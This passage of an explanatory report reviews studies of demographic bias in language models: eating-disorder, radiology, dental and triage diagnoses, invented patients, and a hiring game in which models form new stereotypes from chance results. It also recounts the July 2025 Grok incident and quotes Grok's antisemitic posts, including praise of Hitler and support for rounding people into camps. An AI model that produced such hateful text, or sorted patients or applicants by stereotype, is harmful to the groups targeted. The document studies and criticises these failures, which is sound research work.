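The dizziness gaps were largest when the diagnosis was ambiguous and shrank when the case gave clearer clinical details. The same pattern was more extreme in an experiment on eating disorders. For *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short case descriptions that varied in the patient's race, sex, age, income, English and place of residence. Half described clear anorexia, and the rest were deliberately vague. One vague case described a patient with a recent stressor, weight loss, low motivation and social withdrawal who denied any preoccupation with food. The researchers asked ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, to name the single most likely diagnosis.

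In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the vague ones, the diagnosis depended heavily on the label:

| Patient | Diagnosed with depression | Diagnosed with anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Black | 62% | 15.6% |
| Latine | 71% | 7.4% |
| Asian | not reported as a rate; lower odds than White patients | 46.4% |

Black patients received a depression diagnosis at 2.5 times the rate of White patients (62 ÷ 24.8). McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely to receive the diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio.

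The diagnoses also differed by sex, which the averages don't show. None of the 720 answers about White women was depression, so White men must have received that diagnosis about half the time. Among men, the odds of a depression diagnosis were lower for Black patients than for White ones. The higher overall rate for Black patients therefore came entirely from women. The models rarely recognized anorexia in Latine men, diagnosing it in 7 of 720 cases.

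This is the largest effect of any label in the medical studies, but there are reasons for caution. Oddly, the ten models never diagnosed depression in White women, but did so for about half of White men. The researchers designed the clinical text to be identical within each pair, but a replication should first confirm that every group received the same mix of vague texts, since a mismatch produced a false racial gap in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's tests. Asking for a single diagnosis also magnifies small preferences, whereas a doctor would normally list both conditions and ask more questions. Most of the models are old, although the racial gap in depression diagnoses appeared in all ten.

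### Smaller effects in radiology and dentistry

Newer models are much less sensitive to labels when they interpret medical images. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published diagnostic puzzles with known answers. Each puzzle had eight versions, which combined four racial or ethnic labels with two sexes. The models received the medical history and either the images or a written description of them.

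The researchers found ten statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups when they used a basic prompt. In one of the larger differences, Gemini correctly diagnosed 28.9% of the cases from images when the patient was a Hispanic woman and 25.4% when the patient was a White woman. They found four significant differences when the prompt told the model to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none when they used a chain-of-thought prompt.

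Horiuchi and colleagues' figures are too weak to support their firm conclusion that the models are biased and that Black patients fare worst. They made 288 comparisons without correcting for the number of tests and found 14 significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% threshold (288 × 0.05 = 14.4). Black patients fared worse in four of the ten racial differences, but several of these comparisons overlap, so one unusually low score can produce two or three of them.

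The dental study had a stricter design. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (March 2026), Saravi, Winkler and colleagues gave 705 panoramic X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept the age, complaint and medical history identical and varied only the patient's race and sex. All three models showed small, systematic shifts. Claude gave Black patients a slightly worse prognosis than White patients, by 0.055 on a five-point scale, and GPT-5.4 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Hispanic patients, by 0.052. If each affected patient's rating moved by one whole category, shifts of this size would affect about one patient in 20.

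The choice of model mattered far more. Gemini and GPT-5.4 diagnosed an impacted tooth in about 84% to 85% of the X-rays and usually recommended extraction. Claude diagnosed an impacted tooth in 2.6% and recommended root canal or similar treatment in 97%. At least one of these sets of diagnoses must often be wrong, and a patient could lose a tooth as a result.

The dental study also tested how much the model's recommendations change with minor differences in wording. It compared prompts that listed race and sex as "Not stated" with prompts that left out those two lines. Leaving them out changed how invasive GPT-5.4's recommended treatment was for 78 of the 705 X-rays, or 11%. Filling in an actual race and sex changed it in 8.2% of comparisons. Most of those changes are therefore weak evidence of an effect of race or sex, and the small average shifts are a better measure of the labels' effect.

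The size of a label's effect seems to depend more on the task than on the age of the model, so these results do not show that the effect has faded since 2025. The X-ray and radiology tasks rely mainly on an image or a description of one, and a label has little to add. Labels had large effects on questions that asked for a judgement about mental health or gave unclear symptoms, and GPT-5 was no better than its predecessor on the mental health questions.

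### Chain of thought in triage

The best evidence that reasoning reduces the effect of labels comes from emergency triage. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, took about 190 real emergency patients from a public database and made 12 versions of each, covering two sexes and six racial groups. Seven models assigned each version a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The researchers then asked four of the models to reason first. The table shows the difference in average urgency level between the groups with the highest and lowest priority:

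| Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought | Significant effects that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.66 | 0.23 | race, race combined with sex |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.21 | race, race combined with sex |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.23 | sex |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.14 | none |

Reasoning shrank the gap in every model, but it removed the significant effect only in Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI's o3-mini, which always reasons before it answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not, also showed no significant effect, so a model can avoid one without reasoning. Lee and colleagues' results for these two models contradict their statement that every model showed at least one significant bias.

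Unexpectedly, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women the highest priority, with an average level of 2.38, and White men the lowest, at 3.05. White men also had the lowest or joint-lowest priority in two of the other six models. By contrast, *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which human staff were 41% more likely to give too low a priority to Black men than to White women. Lee and colleagues suggest that post-training against bias may have produced the models' pattern, but they did not test this.

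Chain-of-thought prompts made answers fairer but not more accurate. In a separate test on American hospital records, such a prompt lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 51.0% and raised the share of patients given too low a priority from 31.8% to 35.7%. Answers in that test were scored against nurses' original decisions, which contain errors. On Korean records that experts had reviewed, accuracy stayed at 52%. A hospital that used reasoning to treat groups more equally would still need to check whether the model was missing urgent cases more often.

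The radiology result adds little to this. With 96 comparisons for each type of prompt, chance alone would produce about five significant differences. The basic prompt produced ten and the chain-of-thought prompt produced none. This drop is at most suggestive, because Horiuchi and colleagues did not test whether reasoning made the gaps themselves smaller, and three of the comparisons between men and women only just missed the threshold for significance.

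### Patients that models invent

Reasoning did not have the same benefit when models had to make up a patient. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write cases of 18 medical conditions. They used ten prompts for each condition and ran each prompt 100 times, for 36,000 cases in total. They specified a US population but left the patient's race and sex to the model. They then subtracted each group's real share of patients from its share of the invented ones, and counted any difference above 20 percentage points as significant misrepresentation. The figures for GPT-4 come from an earlier study by Zack and colleagues, whose method they followed:

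| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions that misrepresented at least one racial group | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions that misrepresented the balance of women and men | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Excess of Black patients in the median condition | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

DeepSeek-R1's share of Black patients ranged from 21 percentage points too low to 81 points too high, depending on the condition. Both newer models over-represented Black patients in conditions such as sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease), lupus and high blood pressure. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4 made 97% of its sarcoidosis patients Black. The models generally exaggerated the share of whichever sex was already the majority.

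The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect because Docking and colleagues did not rerun GPT-4 with their own prompts. But they told the newer models to write about the United States, which should have brought the results closer to the real figures. The o3-mini finding is especially informative because the same model showed no significant effect of race or sex in Lee and colleagues' triage test, which supplied the label and required the model to answer from the symptoms. A good result in such a test therefore does not rule out stereotypes when the model chooses the label itself.

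DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning suggests how this happens. Docking and colleagues read its reasoning for 20 cases and found that, before choosing the patient, it explicitly linked diseases to groups with phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing any figures. Such a phrase can be true but still be a poor guide to who the typical patient is. A disease may be more common among Black people than among White people even though most patients with it are White, because White people are a much larger share of the population. In such a case, a model that always assigns the disease to the group with the highest rate will get the typical patient wrong.

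The researchers also consider a milder explanation, that a model asked for one case gives the most recognisable example, as a textbook does. No single invented patient can be unrepresentative, but medical students who practise on hundreds of such cases could come to expect lupus in Black women and overlook it in White men. Nobody has yet shown that the invented cases change how doctors treat real patients, and 20 examples are too few to establish how often R1 reasons this way.

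An invented detail becomes more dangerous once it is in a patient's file. In their GPT-5 study, Omar and colleagues inserted one false medical detail into otherwise ordinary cases. GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. One warning in the prompt cut the rate to 7.67%. Because the false details were medical, the test does not show how GPT-5 would treat an invented race or income, but it shows how readily a model can build on an added premise. Such a detail could reach a doctor through a summary of care records (covered in a later section), among other ways.

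### When a patient's group is relevant

The strongest objection to much of this evidence is that a patient's group can be medically relevant. Diseases occur at different rates in different groups, and a doctor who ignored this would sometimes miss a diagnosis. Horiuchi and colleagues accept that some of the differences they found may reflect sound epidemiology. Lee and colleagues note that a patient's sex can justify a different triage decision, although they assumed it should not, because the American triage guidelines set no separate rules by sex or race.

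HIV shows where a justified base rate ends and a stereotype begins. Docking and colleagues give 40% as the share of US patients with HIV who are Black, from representative studies. To illustrate their measure, they suppose that a model made 60% of its HIV patients Black, which would be an excess of 20 points. The effect on an individual's apparent risk is easier to see with two further assumptions, both roughly right for the United States: that 13% of the population is Black and that 0.4% of all people have HIV. In a population of 100,000, this gives:

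| | Black people | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 13,000 | 87,000 |
| People with HIV if 40% of patients are Black | 160 (1.2%) | 240 (0.28%) |
| People with HIV if 60% of patients are Black | 240 (1.8%) | 160 (0.18%) |

With the real share, a Black person is about 4.5 times as likely to have HIV as someone who is not Black. A doctor who knows nothing else about two patients can legitimately consider HIV slightly sooner for the one who is Black. But nearly 99% of Black people in this example do not have HIV, and 60% of the patients with HIV are not Black. A model that assumed a Black patient was HIV-positive, or failed to consider HIV for a White patient with the right symptoms, would be applying a stereotype even though the statistic behind it is true.

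With the exaggerated share, the ratio rises from 4.5 to 10. The apparent risk for everyone else falls from 0.28% to 0.18%, so the error could delay a test for patients who do not fit the stereotype. The researchers set the threshold for significant misrepresentation at an excess of 20 points, and o3-mini's excess of Black patients in the median condition was more than twice that.

A base rate also matters less as the doctor learns more about the patient. A reliable negative test makes HIV very unlikely, whatever the average rate in the patient's group. This difficulty arises in *Same child, different risk*, in which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots which of two ten-year-olds had a higher risk of obesity. The children differed in one respect, such as race or family income, and the researchers told the chatbots that "all other conditions are equal". They asked about six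 areas, including diet, sleep and family history, first with no risk factor and then with the same risk factor for both children.

When both children had the risk factor, six of the seven chatbots named the Black child rather than the White one as being at higher risk in most areas. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 did so in all six areas. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, always answered that the Black and White children were at equal risk. The chatbots agreed most about income, naming the poorer child in 40 of 42 answers. When the researchers asked general questions about one child without naming a group, none of the 126 answers contained stigmatising language, so checking those answers for offensive wording would not have revealed this pattern.

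American data show higher obesity rates among Black and Hispanic children than among White children, so the six chatbots were repeating a real statistic. But much of the difference comes from unequal access to healthy food, safe places to play and medical care, and the prompt told the chatbots to treat such conditions as equal. Under that assumption, the overall rates don't show which child is at greater risk. Some difference might remain, but showing that would require evidence about otherwise similar children, and the prompt supplied none.

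The wording of the question also encouraged a choice, since "which child" implies that one must be at higher risk. ChatGPT's answer avoids the stereotype, but Wang and colleagues point out that it may come from a learned habit of avoiding racial comparisons. The same habit could lead it to withhold useful information from a parent who asks about real differences between communities. A better answer would give the population figures, explain why they differ, and add that they do not show which of two children in the same circumstances is at higher risk.

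Among the emergency cases, the objection has some force for mental health, because a small difference in risk can justify a large difference in advice. Suppose doctors screen anyone whose risk of depression is above 10%. If one group's risk is 11% and another's is 9%, a model that follows the rule will recommend screening for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. So a rate of 100% for some LGBTQIA+ labels doesn't by itself prove that GPT-5 exaggerated the risk. But the 2025 study found that far more assessments were recommended than were clinically needed, and a stable difference in risk can't easily explain the reversal in the dizziness study. The objection has almost no force for the income gap in scans, since there is no medical reason to think that a richer patient with the same symptoms is more likely to need one.

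## A hiring game: stereotypes formed from chance results

The medical, lending and hiring tests mostly looked for associations that a model already had, such as those learned from its training data. A model can also form a new stereotype while it works, if it learns how its earlier decisions turned out and reads too much into a few of them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, using a hiring game with fictional groups.

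The prompt gives the model the role of a hiring consultant in Toma City, whose residents come from four ancestral villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model sees one vacancy, drawn at random from 20 jobs, and chooses among four applicants, one from each village, with no other information about them. It is then told whether the person it chose was a good fit, and earns one point if so and none if not. The prompt sets the goal of making as many good hires as possible but omits the fact that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job.

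The jobs form four classes, which differ in how much competence and how much warmth (friendliness and trustworthiness) people associate with them:

| | More warmth | Less warmth |
|---|---|---|
| More competence | doctor, psychiatrist, veterinarian, teacher, professor | lawyer, financial adviser, manager, banker, politician |
| Less competence | childcare aide, receptionist, rehabilitation counsellor, waiter, homemaker | janitor, custodian, garbage collector, dishwasher, cashier |

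### The earlier experiment on people

The game comes from a psychology experiment by Bai, Griffiths and Fiske (2025), reported in *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*. They recruited 1,310 people online and paid them more for better recommendations. Some participants chose the applicants themselves, while others watched the mayor choose at random. Those who chose divided the villages more sharply between kinds of work, and afterwards rated the villages as more different in competence and trustworthiness. One participant gave Aimas mostly high-status, trusted jobs and Rekus mostly jobs that were neither high-status nor trusted, and came to see Aimas as competent and trustworthy and Rekus as neither.

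No language model took part in that experiment. Two of its three researchers also worked on the later study, which may be why some press reports confuse the two studies. For example, *AI Doesn’t Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* (2026), by the recruitment-training company SocialTalent, gives the study of language models the title and journal of the paper on people. In the later study, Wu and colleagues compared their models with 200 of the people who had played the standard game in the earlier experiment.

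### How one failure steers later choices

Bai, Griffiths and Fiske explain the mechanism with an imaginary manager who hires from groups identified by colour. The manager hires a blue applicant as a garbage collector, and the applicant does well. When a doctor's post opens, the manager hires another blue applicant, who happens to be one of the few who fail. The next vacancy is for a veterinarian, a job similar to a doctor's, so the manager avoids blue applicants and hires a yellow one, who succeeds. If this continues, yellow applicants will get the medical jobs and blue ones the cleaning jobs. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* (2026) describes the same pattern in a language model, which stopped hiring a group as doctors after one of its members failed and hired them as janitors instead.

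A simple rule for estimating an unknown success rate shows why the first few results matter so much:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (hires + 2)

The manager starts by estimating that applicants from any group have a 1/2 chance of success in a medical job. One failure lowers the estimate for blue applicants to 1/3, and one success raises the estimate for yellow applicants to 2/3. The manager therefore hires another yellow applicant, and a second success raises the yellow estimate to 3/4. The true chance is 90% for everyone, but the estimate for blue applicants stays at 1/3 because the manager only sees the results of people who get the job. Even without the early failure, the first success would have put yellow applicants ahead of any group the manager had not tried.

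Researchers call this a trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Exploiting means repeating what has worked, which is likely to earn a point now. Exploring means trying something less familiar, which may not earn a point but is the only way to discover a better option or correct a false impression. In Toma City, every strategy earns 36 points on average (40 × 0.9), so nobody can tell from the score that anything has gone wrong. The applicants are the ones harmed, because their village determines what work they can get.

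### The stratification index

To measure how strongly a model sorted the villages, Wu and colleagues used a stratification index based on entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If p is the share of a group's hires that went to each class of job, the group's entropy is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A group with a quarter of its hires in each class has an entropy of 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2. A group with all its hires in one class has an entropy of 0. The index is the average of 2 − H over the groups and over repeated runs of the game, so it is 0 when every group is spread evenly and 2 when every group works in only one class. In an invented run with ten hires per village, the calculation looks like this:

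| Village | Doctors and similar | Lawyers and similar | Childcare aides and similar | Janitors and similar | H | 2 − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufa | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Aima | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Reku | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Weki | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.97 | 0.03 |

The index for this run is (2 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.03) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.92. Wu and colleagues report these scores:

| Who assigns the jobs | Stratification index |
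|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above 0 because ten hires rarely divide evenly among four classes. For example, a group whose hires split 4, 4, 1 and 1 scores 0.28. Small samples therefore push the index upward, as Lum and colleagues found with other measures of disparity, so scores should be compared with 0.25 rather than 0. The models exceeded that baseline by 1.14 and people exceeded it by 0.59, so by this measure the models sorted the villages nearly twice as strongly. A group would score 1.83 if about 39 of every 40 hires were in one class and the other was in a second class.

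The index does not capture how much work each group gets. A model that gave Tufas every job, spread evenly over the four classes, would score close to 0 even though the other villages had no work. The index also measures allocation, whereas a stereotype is a belief. The human participants rated the villages afterwards, which supports calling their result a stereotype. For the models, the evidence is mainly the pattern of their choices.

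### Evidence that the stereotypes were new

Within each run, the villages were sharply separated by job, but which village got which jobs varied a great deal between runs, as one would expect if early chance results had set the pattern. Wu and colleagues checked this variation because a model might have linked "Tufa" with medicine from the start, perhaps because of how the word sounds. In that case, Tufas would tend to become doctors in every run.

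They then repeated the game with White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants and with jobs that people stereotypically associate with each group, such as surgeon, janitor, nanny and programmer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash again scored high, between 1.21 and 1.52, but this time each group got similar jobs from run to run. With familiar groups, most of the pattern seems to have come from training.

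The researchers also gave five models single vacancies, with no earlier results to learn from, and pooled 400 choices for each model and type of prompt. The index ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. With 400 hires spread over all four villages, chance alone should produce only about 0.02. The researchers describe the results as well below the random baseline, but that baseline, 0.25, is for 40 hires. So Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.23, and Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.19, probably had slight preferences from the start when they answered without reasoning. Those preferences could have influenced the first few hires, but they are much too small to explain an average of 1.39.

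### Better on a benchmark, worse in the game

Wu and colleagues compared older and newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and smaller and larger versions of Llama and Qwen. The newer and larger models generally stratified more in the hiring game, although more advanced models do better on BBQ, a standard bias benchmark. Many BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, and the correct response to those is to say so.

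Their explanation is that better models draw more precise inferences from earlier results. An older model that only partly uses the feedback will choose more randomly and so score closer to 0.25, which is little evidence of fairness. The two tests also differ in that BBQ gives credit for declining to guess about a person, while in Toma City the model has to choose someone in every round and is told only where the candidates come from. A good BBQ score therefore does little to predict what a model will do once it has earlier results to learn from.

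### Attempts to reduce the sorting

Most of the remedies that Wu and colleagues tried had a limited effect. One was to change the temperature, but a higher temperature adds little variety if the model strongly prefers one answer. For example, if the model gives Tufa a probability of 99.9%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 only lowers that to about 95%.

Chain of thought helped in some versions of the game, but reasoning does not always prevent stratification, since o3 always reasons before it answers and scored 1.83. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also continued to stratify, scoring 1.11 and 1.42 respectively, when they ran as agents that alternate between reasoning and using a tool to assign the job.

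Making success rarer encourages exploration, because a model that keeps failing has no winning choice to repeat. With a 10% chance of success for everyone, Llama 4 Maverick scored 1.23 when it answered directly and 0.31 with chain of thought. But only GPT-4o answering directly and Claude Sonnet 4 with chain of thought fell below the random baseline. The researchers then gave GPT-4o more realistic odds, ranging from 6% to 87%, based on its own estimates of the share of people who could do each job. Its scores rose to 0.82 without chain of thought and 0.60 with it. Employers could not use this remedy, because they cannot make their vacancies harder to fill well to keep a model exploring.

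More information about each person is a more practical option. In another version of the game, the model worked for the Canadian immigration ministry and placed refugees in 15 cities across four regions. The refugees belonged to the Taz, Udi, Ket and Tofa, real peoples so small that the model was unlikely to have strong associations with them. Adding details about each refugee lowered the index by these average amounts:

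| Details added | Reduction in the index |
|---|---|
| Age | 0.43 |
| Education | 0.59 |
| Age and education | 0.70 |
| Hair colour | 0.25 |
| Tattoo shape | 0.44 |
| Hair colour and tattoo shape | 0.42 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that relevant details help more than irrelevant ones. That holds for education, but the shape of a tattoo helped as much as age did. Some of the benefit may come from giving the model something other than ethnicity to attribute a success or failure to. If so, the model could be replacing one false generalisation with another, for instance by sending graduates to one region, and an index that tracks only ethnicity would not detect it. With age and education included, most models came close to random assignment, though Gemini and Claude stayed at around 0.7.

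Appeals to fairness sometimes lowered the index, but far less than changing the objective did. The researchers tried adding "Try to be fair in your decisions" to the prompt, describing Toma City as a place that values diversity, and using a system prompt that listed equality and fairness among the model's values. Anti-bias instructions had mixed results in lending and hiring too. In this game, the appeal also competes with a points system, and "fair" could be interpreted to allow hiring whichever group has done best so far.

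The remedy that worked reliably was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the model earned an extra:

bonus = 1 ÷ (1 + the number of people from that village already hired for that class of job)

Suppose a model has hired three Tufas for medical jobs and no Wekis. Hiring another Tufa would earn a bonus of 1/4, and hiring a first Weki would earn 1. Even if the model put the chance of success at 90% for the Tufa and only 50% for the Weki, hiring the Weki would be worth more (0.5 + 1 = 1.5, against 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15). With this bonus, every model except Gemini scored below both the random baseline and people playing with the same bonus. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske had found that a diversity bonus made people spread their hires more widely, but they warned that institutions may resist paying for demographic diversity.

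### The cost of the bonus when groups differ

If the groups differ, a bonus for variety also rewards some worse choices. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which each village was secretly best at one class of job, and the bonus lowered the success rate. In a separate experiment with smaller differences, for each class of job, one village had a 90% chance of success and the others had 85%, 80% and 75%. Always hiring from the best village would produce an average of 36 good hires in 40 rounds, compared with 33 if the hires were spread evenly.

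That counts as a loss only if the model would otherwise have found the best village. In the same experiment, which did not include the bonus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best village for a job only 26.3% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. They did no better after 80 rounds. The groups here were unequal, but the models behaved much as they did when the groups were equal, and missed the real differences. This weakens the defence that sticking with an early success is harmless because all the groups are equal.

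The task was hard, though, because 40 hires give only two or three results for each combination of village and job class. A recruiter who tried every village equally often and then counted the successes would name the best one only about a third of the time after 40 rounds, and about 39% of the time after 80. The models did worse than that, but drawing any firm conclusion about a group from so few hires would be a larger mistake, for a person or a model.

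### From 40 rounds to agents with memory

The strongest objection to the game is that it encourages the behaviour it then counts as bias. The applicants differ only by village, the prompt mentions that jobs may need different skills, and the points reward any pattern the model can find. Real applications contain far more information, which the refugee experiment suggests would reduce the sorting considerably. The game is better evidence that models overreact to a few results than that they would segregate a real workforce this sharply.

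Outside the game, an employer may need months to find out whether a new hire is any good, and many résumé-screening tools never receive that information. The model does not change during the game, and results accumulate only in the text it receives, so a tool that scores each application in a fresh session cannot form a stereotype in this way. The risk applies to systems that keep a record of results, such as an agent that saves notes on past hires and consults them before the next decision. Slow feedback might make the problem worse, since the agent would have only a few results to rely on for a long time.

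The sorting does not seem to depend on points. Wu and colleagues found similar sorting when the model assigned military conscripts from four clans to training branches and received only short reports on how the conscripts had adapted.

Sharing results between agents can concentrate hiring even further. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025), ten GPT-4o agents hired from ten equally good groups for 200 rounds. When the agents saw one another's results, about 80% of all hires came from a single group. When each agent saw only its own results, every group received between 5% and 15% of hires. Each agent could still have favoured a different group, but applicants could then apply to another agent. When one group was better than the rest, sharing raised the number of successful hires by 4.75%. A vendor that pooled hiring results from many clients would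 face the same trade-off, and an unlucky early result at one company could count against a group at all of them.

The main scores come from models that are now old. Tech Brew reports that the newest models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and that newer models still stratified more than their predecessors. Even those three are several releases behind the strongest models of late 2026.

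Ordinary paired audits would probably miss this kind of bias because they usually start a new session for every case, so the model has no earlier results to generalise from. Averaging over many copies of the agent would not help either, because one copy might keep Tufas out of medicine while another kept out Wekis, and the gaps would cancel out. An employer that uses an agent with memory would need to audit that particular agent with its accumulated record, and repeat the audit as the record grows.

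## Grok in July 2025: instructions that led to antisemitic posts

In the hiring game, models drew false lessons from earlier results in their input. The operator's system prompt can also mislead a model. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Adolf Hitler on the social network X. xAI blamed a few lines of instructions. Grok was not making or advising on a decision about a person, but the incident is relevant to such decisions because those lines were general instructions about tone and none mentioned Jews.

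### Earlier prompt changes in 2025

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a post, and it often replies publicly in fewer than 450 characters. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes four of Grok's failures in 2025. In February, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added it and that the company had since removed it.

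In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok's answer did not mention baseball. There is no evidence of such a genocide. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees changing them without review. That month, Grok also cast unfounded doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

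The South African instruction was easy to connect to Grok's replies because it named its subject, but the connection was harder to see with the July instructions.

### From the July 4 update to the shutdown

The evidence for the July events varies in quality, and one important step is known only from xAI:

| Time (Pacific) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| July 4 | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" | Musk's public post |
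| July 5 | Grok names Jewish executives as the group behind "subversive" themes in films | Press reports of public posts |
| July 6 or 7 | xAI adds two lines about media bias and political correctness | Published system prompt |
| July 7, about 11 p.m. | An update adds old instructions to Grok's input | xAI's account only |
| July 8 | Grok praises Hitler | Screenshots and press reports |
| July 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables Grok on X | Press reports; the exact time comes from xAI |
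| July 11, late evening | xAI apologises and names the lines it blames | xAI's public statement |

The July 5 exchange began when a user remarked that films become hard to enjoy "once you know". When asked what there was to know, Grok listed "anti-white stereotypes" and "forced diversity", Fast Company (2025) reported. Another user then asked which group was responsible. A month earlier, according to the technology site eWeek, Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" of the media antisemitic.

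The two lines in the published prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) dates the change to Monday, July 7, while other accounts date it to the day before.

The worst posts came on July 8, after a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok treated the account as genuine and wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. In a later reply, it called it effective to round people up, take away their rights and send them to camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler".

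These posts contain a stereotype about people with Jewish surnames, and their hostility also makes them prejudiced. The harm was representational, since nobody lost a job or a loan because of them, but a call to put people in camps is serious even without such consequences.

Besides its antisemitic posts, Grok posted vulgar comments about politicians in Turkey and Poland, according to the Associated Press's *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025). A Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok, and Poland's digital minister said he would report it to the European Commission.

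### The lines that xAI blamed

In its apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, xAI blamed an update to the code that runs before the language model, not the model itself. The update was active for about 16 hours. According to the full statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, it added 11 instructions that xAI had previously retired. The company then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find out which of them cause a problem. It singled out three instructions:

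- to speak bluntly, without worrying about offending "politically correct" people
- to pick up the tone and language of the user's post, along with its context, and answer in the same vein
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the answer engaging

xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its usual values and to follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

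Two of the three lines are about imitating the user and have no political content. The other retired instructions included a commitment to neutrality and a requirement that Grok admit when it was guessing. These evidently did not prevent the posts, though one might have expected them to help.

xAI said it had deleted the retired instructions, rerun the threads that had set off the bad replies, and added monitoring and further checks before release. It also dropped the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt for Grok 3, the model then in use. That change was less thorough than it looked, because the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, contained a similar permission, as The Decoder reported.

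### How an instruction about tone can produce hateful text

Post-training makes a model unlikely to praise Hitler, but it also teaches the model to follow its system prompt. When these two learned tendencies conflict, the model's reply depends on the rest of the input. A model told to match the tone of a post will usually reply politely to a polite post, but is more likely to write a hateful reply to a hateful one. Telling the model that it may offend people also removes one of the constraints against such a reply.

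Such an instruction can therefore pass a test that uses only ordinary posts. In its statement, xAI describes a standard procedure for testing the system prompt against the range of people who use X, but does not say whether the July 7 update went through it.

A small increase in the chance of a hateful reply matters when the instruction applies to every conversation. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a day, and the chance that a reply is hateful rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. The expected number of hateful replies would rise from one a day to 100, although 99.99% of replies would still be acceptable.

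Grok's earlier posts can also influence its later ones. Each reply becomes part of the thread, so the model reads its own earlier text when someone asks a follow-up question. xAI said that the instructions reinforced whatever leaning a user had already triggered. A similar feedback loop affected Grok 4. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison quotes xAI as saying that the new model searched the web when asked for its surname and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI then told Grok in its prompt not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

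Several of these inputs gave Grok extra premises. One was the instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased, which applied a claim about the world to every conversation about current events. Another came from the Steinberg account. Its owner had invented a person, and Grok used that person's remarks to generalise about a surname.

The New York Times came closest to an experiment on Grok's prompts when its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, with the May 16 prompt Grok declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the July 6 prompt it associated the left with more violent incidents. By July 11, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions.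 A version for businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

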